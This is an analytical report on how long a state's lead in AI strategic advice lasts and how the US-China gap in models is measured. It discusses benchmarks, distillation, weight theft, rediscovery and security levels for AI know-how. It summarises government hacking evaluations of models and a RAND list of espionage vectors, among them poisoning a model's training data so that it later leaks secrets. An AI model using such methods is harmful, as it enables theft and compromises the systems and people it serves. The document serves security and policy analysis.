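# How quickly superior strategic AI spreads to rival states

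## What a lead in strategic advice is and how it can end

A strategic advisory system is an AI model that a government consults on questions of strategy, together with the software, data, computers and users around it. A state has an advisory lead when its system is better than any its rival can use. The lead ends when the rival gets something as good. How long this takes depends on how AI capabilities spread. Some companies publish their models and some sell access to them. Rivals can also imitate a model, steal it or build their own. The United States and China are the main case because the strongest models come from those two countries, but either could hold the lead, and other states can get AI capabilities in the same ways.

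### What the system does, and what "better" means

Most of the work resembles ordinary staff work. An official describes a situation, and the system forecasts what will happen next, lists options with their likely consequences, predicts the rival's reply, or drafts an opening position for a negotiation. SCSP (2025), an American think tank on technology and national security, argued that good AI early warning would give leaders more time to respond to a crisis, and called this a contribution to "decision advantage". CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tests which courses of action models recommend. In one group of scenarios, a model can advise a state to ally with others against a threat, side with the stronger power, leave resistance to other states, or build up its own strength.

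An advisory lead requires only that leaders listen to the AI's advice, and they still make the decisions. RAND's *AI as Strategist* describes a scenario in which governments go further and hand decisions to AI systems, each judging the intentions of countries guided by other AI systems. Handing over decisions raises separate problems.

One state's system is better if its users make better decisions with it than they would with the rival's. War Room (2024) described a small example, a war college seminar in which only one student, Barry, had an AI strategy adviser. Classmates called this "unfair", and in the third lesson they demanded to see the adviser. One seminar is weak evidence about statecraft, but it shows how quickly people can want an advantage they see someone else has.

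Measuring the difference between two such systems is harder. TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page collects tests of this skill, which consist of strategy games and forecasting questions. The page notes that the games have an uncertain relation to real political decisions and that forecasting is only one part of strategy. Comparisons between countries therefore usually use general ability instead. The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests and scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the method estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability level that best predicts all of a model's results.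 A specialised model can score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field, so a government with a purpose-built strategy model could be further ahead, or less far behind, than its country's index scores suggest.

### How a model is made, run and copied

An AI model of this kind is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.7 trillion of them, according to Fortune (2026). During training, computers set these numbers by running the model on enormous amounts of text and many practice problems, repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, takes a great many specialised chips and a lot of know-how.

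Training produces a file. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can do it without repeating the training. Copying the file matters so much because training is the expensive part. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and the more tokens a government's staff put through the system, the more computing they need.

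The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. They often do this through an API, an interface that lets their software send questions and get answers back. The developer can cut off an API customer's access.

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, can also transfer some of a model's ability without its weights. In an example listed by Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek took a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained it further on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1, and published the result in January 2025. DeepSeek owned R1, but the method needs only a model's answers, and a rival may be able to collect those through an API.

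### Exclusive for how long, and ahead for how long

"How long will the lead last?" can mean how long one particular capability stays exclusive or how long a state stays ahead. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 was announced, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated a single strong showing as the end of American superiority, though it granted that newer American systems could restore some of the lead. Four months later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China might be up to nine months behind. The blogger thezvi complained in *On Kimi K3* that commentators repeatedly declare the whole lead gone after a Chinese company releases a model and somebody cites one impressive test result.

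A rival that is always seven months behind gets every capability the leader develops but never catches up. If the leader's system learns to do something useful in January, the rival's can do it in August. By then the leader has made seven more months of progress, which the rival will match the following March. Something close to this has happened between the United States and China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

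A case from computer security shows that a lead can end for one ability while continuing across a wider set. Anthropic tested whether models could take full control of a target program, and Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the results in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, succeeded in 6% of trials, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded in 4%. Two earlier models, one American and one Chinese, never succeeded. So this ability had stopped being exclusive in under six months. Yet on a wider set of security tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

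Which of the two durations matters depends on what the advice is for. A government that wants to win one negotiation, or foresee one move in a crisis, needs a capability its rival lacks that month. In a long contest the continuing difference matters more, but only if extra ability keeps improving results. Some strategic problems may have a ceiling, so that once both sides have competent advice, a further seven months of progress helps the leader very little. In others, slightly better advice may give an advantage every time. Nobody has good evidence on how strategic problems divide between these kinds, so a permanent seven-month lead could be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

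The time one model spends at the top of the rankings is a different figure. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The models that displaced them were also American, so these figures reflect competition between companies, and a government can learn little from them about its rival.

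### Looking back and looking forward

Even "seven months behind" is ambiguous. scaling01 distinguishes two measures:

- The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the level the follower has now.
- The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the level the leader has now.

Published figures are usually backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap can only be forecast until the follower catches up. But a government that has just acquired the best system needs the forward-looking gap to know how long it alone will have advice of that quality.

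Epoch AI's scores show how much the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.1. The best Chinese model that day was DeepSeek-R1, at 139.7. American developers had first passed R1's level on 17 December 2024, with o1, so the backward-looking gap was four months. No Chinese model scored above o3 until Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, so the forward-looking gap was more than nine months.

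The distance in points was the same in both directions, about seven. The speeds differed. American developers had just sped up, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: their best score rose ten points in the seven months up to o3. The best Chinese score needed a year, from R1 to Kimi K2.5, to rise eight and a half. As a rule of thumb,

backward-looking gap = distance in points ÷ the leader's recent speed

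forward-looking gap = distance in points ÷ the follower's coming speed

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. A leader improving at 14 points a year gains 7 points in six months, while a follower improving at 6 points a year needs 14 months to gain the same 7. If the follower instead repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, including the speed-up, it gains those points in the same time the leader did. It takes longer when the leader speeds up and the follower cannot do the same after that delay.

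The exact lags depend on how they are measured, because scores jump with each release. In the o3 example, they are four and nine months if each score is dated by the first model to pass it. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring releases changes them to roughly five and a half and eight months, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. For the summer of 2026, scaling01 estimated that, looking back, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind, and forecast that Chinese developers would need about nine to 11 months from the release of Mythos Preview to match it.

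A government that gets a model while it is still internal starts its lead earlier than a comparison of public releases would show. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement.

### The fastest route

These gaps compare models that each country's developers have made. They leave out the possibility that the rival simply uses the leader's model. Anyone able to buy access to o3 in April 2025 had o3-level answers that week, whatever Chinese laboratories could build. A lead can end by five routes:

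| Route | The wait is over when | Copying consists of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | a developer publishes weights as good as the leader's | downloading a file |
| Purchase | a developer sells access that the rival can reach | opening an account |
| Distillation | the rival can collect the model's answers | gathering answers and training on them |
| Theft | an intruder or insider reaches the weights | getting the file out |
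| Independent rediscovery | the rival's own researchers start work | research and training |

A lab can announce a model before it publishes the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Rivals that want to download the model can do so only from the later date. They can also rediscover the advance themselves, which is usually easier than the original discovery because the leader's success shows which direction works.

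After copying comes a step the table omits, putting the model into use. The rival has to find computers to run it, connect it to its own secret information, and get officials to consult it and take the answers seriously. For each route, then,

time = wait until the route opens + time to copy + time to put into use

and the leader's exclusivity lasts as long as the fastest route takes.

In an example with invented numbers, a rival can end the lead by four routes. Distillation takes eight months: three until the leader's developer starts selling the model, three to gather answers and train on them, and two to put the result into use. The rival cannot buy enough access to run its government on the leader's model directly. The open-weight route takes ten months, with eight until an equally good model is released and two to put it into use. Rediscovery takes 11 months and theft 14. The lead therefore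 lasts eight months. If the leader stops the developer from selling the model at all, the distillation route closes and the lead lasts ten months, until the rival has the open-weight model in use. Closing the fastest route extends the lead only until the next-fastest route is complete. Anything that slows the final step on every route, such as a shortage of suitable chips, lengthens them all.

Uncertainty about how long each route takes shortens the expected lead, because the lead ends when a rival completes the fastest one. Suppose there are two routes, each independently as likely to take four months as 12. Each takes eight months on average, but the lead lasts 12 months only if both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average lead is six months. A government that estimates each route separately and takes the shortest average will tend to expect too long a lead.

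The model is an aid to thought, and it leaves out at least three important things. One is that a copy can be partial. The model treats a copy as either complete or absent, but distillation in particular may produce a system that matches the original on some questions and fails on others. If a rival gained most of the leader's forecasting skill but little of its negotiating skill, part of the lead would be over, and it would be hard to say exactly when it ended.

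It also treats the routes as separate, when a rival can combine them and catch up faster than by any one route alone. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem relays an explanation of how Chinese laboratories keep up, in which DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others close the remaining distance with further training of their own. A stolen document could likewise shorten a rival's independent research, even if no weights were stolen.

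The formula gives how long one system stays exclusive, and a state stays ahead only if it has the next system in use before that period ends. American developers have so far released better models quickly enough for this. In Epoch AI's scores, they set 13 successive highs between September 2024 and June 2026, one every seven or eight weeks. But governments may well replace their systems more slowly than laboratories release models. If the leading state's officials get a new model once a year and the rival's officials have an equal one seven months later, the two sides have equally good advice for the remaining five months, even though the leader's laboratories never lose first place.

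## How far rivals' models trail the leading ones

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. They measure general ability or hacking skill, because good tests exist for those. Anyone who wants to know the gap in strategic advice has to infer it from these results.

### How test scores become months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, runs its own tests on Chinese models instead of relying on their developers' figures. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, on nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026).

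A plain average would treat a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological exams. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the models' right and wrong answers. A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI can score a model that hasn't taken every test, because other models' results show how hard its questions were. Epoch AI's index is based on the same idea.

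On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds, because it scored 460 points higher. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 60% chance.

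To convert a gap in points into months, a tester has to decide when the leader was at the rival's current level, and there is more than one reasonable way to date that. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6, slightly above GPT-5's 150. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind. But American models stayed close to GPT-5's level until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Counting from the day American models clearly passed that level, it was only five months behind.

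Epoch AI uses the second method. CAISI draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models and measures the distance between the lines, which smooths out the jumps.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Until the follower releases a better model, the gap grows by a day every day. Epoch AI averages over all days, including the long waits between releases, while government testers usually examine a model just after its release, when the gap is smallest.

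### General ability

Epoch AI puts the average lag between Chinese and American models at seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The longest lag was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model surpassed it in May 2024.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models are lower. In October 2025 it put them an average of three and a half months behind the best models, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026 the gap was four months, or eight points on the index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind.

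These numbers are smaller than seven for two reasons. First, open-weight models have not always been Chinese. In 2024 Llama 3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, drew level with the best closed model for a time, which narrowed the open-weight gap but not China's. Second, Epoch AI used a lenient test for catching up. It refits the index many times on resampled test results and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these refits. Requiring the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher raises the 2026 gap from four months to six, which is the better figure for a government that wants to know whether its rival has an equally good model.

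CAISI's results are similar. In April it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, and so about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then placed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. Some of the apparent two-month narrowing may come from a change in the tests. Abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly, was one of five equally weighted fields in the April evaluation, but the later assessment didn't test it.

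Another approach is to pick a leading model and measure how long open-weight models take to beat it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that studies chips and AI. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), chose tests typical of each, scaled the scores so that the best result on each test was 100, and averaged them. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

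That conclusion rests on three eras, and the last halving depends on measuring from the release of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the study's own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 was also never first on Epoch AI's index, since Gemini 3 Pro had come out six days earlier with a higher score.

Epoch AI's scores give longer gaps when measured by how long a leading model stayed ahead of every Chinese model. GPT-5 stayed ahead for more than eight months, close to o3's nine, until Kimi K2.6 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max passed it on the same day. Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead after six months, at the end of May 2026, but Kimi K3 had passed it by mid-July if scaling01 correctly calculated K3's preliminary score as 155.5. These gaps are rough because each score is uncertain by several points, so the order of two models with similar scores can easily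 be wrong.

### Hacking ability

Governments have studied hacking more closely than any other ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. The best known of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. This gap of four to seven months was smaller than the six to ten months the institute measured for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

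The network result is relevant here because it depends on keeping a plan going over many steps. UK AISI treats it as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used few networks and because, when a model stops making progress, the testers can't tell whether it lacked a specific hacking skill or lost track of its plan.

The comparison also stopped just before a jump. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking that UK AISI had ever seen, and the institute warned that its four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Kimi K3, in July, was the first test of this. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the following results:

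| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws exploited to the point of running any code the attacker likes (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Previously, only a few closed models could do this. The testers gave no gap in months, but their scores suggest that Kimi K3 was roughly three to five months behind. It did better than GLM-5.2, which was level with a model from February. It did worse than GPT-5.5, from April, at building attacks from known browser flaws (32% against the 41% that CAISI had recorded). Its overall hacking score is unusually uncertain because it comes from this one test.

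In August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) suggested that the gap had almost closed. Two months later, Epoch AI measured it at six to seven months. American developers may have pulled away again after April, but Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so their two figures aren't enough to show a trend.

### Why the figures disagree

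DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much depends on who chooses the tests. On the results that DeepSeek selected for publication, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper was more modest, and the Council on Foreign Relations quotes its admission that the model was about three to six months behind. CAISI found eight. A selection of CAISI's scores shows where the disagreement comes from:

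| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public) | mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | natural science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it in software, by five points on a public test and by 16 points on a test whose questions CAISI keeps private.

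The same difference appeared across a much larger set of 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, when open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. A developer can train a model on a public test's questions, sometimes by accident when they appear in web text, or on very similar problems. Both raise the model's score more than its ability. American developers do this too, but judging by these gaps, developers of open-weight models seem to do more of it or gain more from it.

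Private tests can understate a model's ability. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the model's scores. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's V4 Pro on machines it rented itself, and it checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. On balance the private figures are more believable, especially for a government that will ask questions no developer has seen.

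The measured gap also depends on the mix of fields tested. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 trails by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. Agent work and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It was weaker at research-level mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Cloutier and colleagues write that they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may beat it on their own SemiAnalysis tests. Their preference is only anecdotal evidence.

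#### Percentages

Some of the most widely reported figures give the gap as a percentage difference in performance rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, compares US and Chinese models this way. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, but the figure comes from Bloomberg's analysts.

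The gap in test scores can shrink without the delay getting shorter. In an invented example, the leader scores 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% on a test at six-month intervals, and the follower gets the same scores six months later. The gap falls from 20 points to ten and then to five, but the follower remains six months behind. As both sides approach full marks, there is less room for a difference. The mathematics scores above are already close to full marks.

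The Stanford AI Index compares models using scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to Fortune (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The percentage is arbitrary because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's score would change no vote or ranking, but it would raise the 2.7% to more than 8%. On a scale of this kind, a 39-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time, so the two countries' models were close to interchangeable for casual questions. This is weak evidence of how they compare on the difficult questions on which a government would most want help.

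#### A government grading its own country's companies

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in American companies being ahead. The Decoder, a German technology news site, wrote that the centre probably has a political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one.

It is reasonable to suspect CAISI of bias, and outsiders can't fully check its work, because PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, belongs to CAISI and is secret. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it published several results that favour the Chinese models, including that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 is six months behind also matches the estimate Cloutier and colleagues got from their own tests.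 UK AISI, which has no domestic developer to favour in this comparison, found V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, and on "The Last Ones" V4 Pro scored below a model seven months older. The choice of tests may still be somewhat biased, but there is little sign that CAISI's results are far off.

Chinese experts tend to estimate a shorter gap. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now behind by two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. This fits the test results well, as V4 Pro was closest on school-style questions and furthest behind on abstract reasoning and long software tasks.

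#### What the comparisons leave out

All of these comparisons miss unreleased models, and Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its own figure may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

The gaps also reflect the conditions under which developers worked. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese models' abilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar means. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, and they think distillation is the most important American contribution to examine because it may matter a lot and looks fixable. A measured advisory lead of six months would likewise already include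 the effect of any help the follower got, and it could grow if the leader cut off that help.

China's models may have begun to fall further behind. At the end of November 2026, Ahmed estimated that they trailed by up to nine months, and connected the lag with export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the gaps on private tests were already about that long in the spring, so the estimate alone is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

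### What this suggests about strategic advice

None of these figures measures strategic advice, and UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The CSIS benchmark covers foreign policy but doesn't measure how good a model's advice is.

Forecasting tests come closer to measuring strategic ability. ForecastBench asks models for the probability of events that have not happened yet. Developers can't train on answers that don't exist yet, so in this respect it is stricter than any private test. If forecasting follows the general pattern, the gap is probably nearer to the eight to ten months seen on private tests than to the four to six seen on public ones. This is an inference from other tests, and forecasting could turn out differently.

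A gap of that length might be hard to see in forecasting scores. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. If events each have a 70% chance of happening, a perfectly informed forecaster says 70% every time and averages 0.21, while a worse one who says 60% every time averages 0.22. An error of ten percentage points raises the score by only 0.01 because most of the score comes from chance that nobody can predict. Telling two such forecasters apart takes a great many questions, and two systems could have almost equal scores even if one was noticeably better on the few questions that decided a crisis.

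Games of negotiation have a different weakness, which is that a player's result depends on who else is playing. In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, seven players make alliances in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Success requires persuading others and guessing when they will break their word, which is much closer to statecraft than a mathematics exam is. But a tournament only ranks the models against each other. To show how many months a Chinese model was behind, it would also have to include older American models.

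Two of the abilities that testers have compared across countries look most relevant to strategic advice. Advisers often face situations without a close precedent, and on ARC-AGI-2, which tests reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, V4 Pro solved 46% while GPT-5.5 solved 79%. Advisers also have to carry a plan through many steps, and in "The Last Ones" Kimi K3 got a little over half way on average while the best American models nearly finished. Both gaps are much larger than the 3% gap reported in headlines. Unlike diplomacy, however, both tests have right answers that a computer can check, and a developer can train a model intensively on problems of that kind. American developers may have an advantage in diplomacy because they have more business customers, whose use of the models shows where the advice fails. Or the whole field may be improving at diplomacy so slowly that a gap of eight months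 makes little practical difference.

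## Which parts of a state's advisory system can be copied

Measurements so far cover only the gaps between models, but an advisory system also includes software, data, computers and users. Some of these parts fit on a disk and work anywhere, while others become worthless within days of being stolen.

In the table, "alone" means that the rival gets this part and has to supply all the others itself.

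| Part | Form | How easily it leaves | How fast it goes stale | What a rival gains by having it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | One very large file | With difficulty, if the developer keeps it on guarded servers | Months, as better models appear | A model as good as the leader's, if it has computers to run it |
| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, talk, memory | Easily, since some fit in a few sentences | Weeks to years | The ability to build better models later |
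| Software around the model (instructions, tools, search) | Source code and text | Easily, as ordinary files on many machines | Months, because it has to change with the model | Better results from its own model, and clues to how the leader's government works |
| Training data from classified reporting | An archive, with traces in the weights | With difficulty in bulk, easily in small pieces | Weeks for current affairs, years for background | Knowledge of what the leader knows, and perhaps of who told it |
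| Live intelligence feeds | A continuing stream | Only while the spy keeps access | Hours to days | A picture of the world that soon ages |
| Record of past advice and outcomes | A database | With difficulty in bulk | Years | Examples to train on, and evidence of how the leader decides |
| Computers | Chips, buildings, power supply | Nobody can copy them, so the rival has to buy or build its own | A few years | The capacity to run whatever model it has |
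| Skilled officials | Habit and judgement | With the person, or through talk | Years, though each new model changes what works | Better use of its own system |

There is public evidence about weights, insights and software. Governments reveal little about the other five parts, so those rows are inferences based on each part's nature.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

An algorithmic insight can be as small as a new way of wording a model's instructions or as large as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how attackers could obtain such know-how and what it would take to stop them.

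Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are a file, which a developer can keep on a few servers and forbid staff to copy onto laptops. Ideas can't be confined this way because researchers need them in their code, slides, messages and heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are also simple enough to pass on in conversation. The attention mechanism underlies most of today's language models, and participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea as simple as that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

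The study lists 44 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that an attacker might combine in one operation. Most also threaten weights. Six are specific to insights:

- getting information from former employees
- drawing it out of current staff in conversation
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

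Twenty experts in AI and security rated how feasible each attack would be for attackers of different strengths. They ranked human intelligence first, a category that covers everything from bribery to careless talk. This ranking is their judgement, and nobody has checked it against a count of actual leaks. The experts also thought almost any attacker could feasibly attack through third-party software, so a company that trained its staff to keep quiet would still have a serious computer security problem.

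Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then define five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it asks of researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Little beyond ordinary computer security |
| ISL2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
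| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Work in codenamed compartments, without personal devices |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Report relationships and accept strict limits on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Work only at isolated sites, possibly living there |

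The main defence is to divide the know-how into compartments so that no one person has all of it. At ISL5 nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward in AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. The experts agreed that the upper levels are costly but disagreed about whether the protection is worth it. The same restrictions could also slow the research that a leading state needs to stay ahead.

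Stolen weights work at once, while a stolen insight needs chips, data and engineers before it produces anything, but the insight can improve every model the rival builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. On that estimate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing and methods eight months out of date can do only what the leader could do with a twentieth of its computing. If the rival steals all the leader's current methods, it rises to a tenth, but eight months later it is back at a twentieth unless it has made progress of its own or stolen again.

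Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying ideas is unlikely to bring a developer with much less computing power level with the leaders, because the leaders have the same ideas and more chips to use them on. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

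### What rivals can work out for themselves

Stealing an idea saves a rival only the time it would have needed to find the idea itself, which can be short. The clearest example comes from biology. At the end of 2020, Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than any other method. It outlined its approach at a conference but did not yet publish the details.

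In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) describe trying to match AlphaFold 2 from DeepMind's outline. They tried many ways of combining five features that DeepMind had mentioned. Their best design, RoseTTAFold, processes a protein's sequence, the distances within it and its three-dimensional structure at the same time, whereas AlphaFold 2 processes the structure after the other two. By 15 May 2021, RoseTTAFold was in public tests on proteins with unpublished structures, where it beat every other system entered. The paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's account of its method.

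So the imitators needed about seven months, and their model was still less accurate. On the proteins from DeepMind's original demonstration, Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy at 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested that part of the difference might be because their hardware limited the size of the models they could try.

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had released a preview of its own reasoning model by November, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) calls its performance comparable to o1's. Other Chinese companies were close behind. Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* describes models from Moonshot and StepFun,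 although StepFun compared its own mainly with the weaker o1-preview and o1-mini. American competitors may have been even faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others put serious effort into it. But R1 is a weaker example of rediscovery than RoseTTAFold. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the answers of OpenAI's models. If they were right, some of R1's ability came from distillation.

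In both cases the leader had shown the world that its method worked. If a government develops a better way of producing strategic advice and uses it only in secret, its rivals do not see that it works, so they may take much longer to find it or never look. Secrecy protects only what the government adds to the underlying model. Most of an advisory system's ability comes from the model itself, and if a company sells that model, it also advertises what the model can do.

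### What one insider carried off

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. A rival would have learned from them how to build machines for training and running models, but would not have obtained a model.

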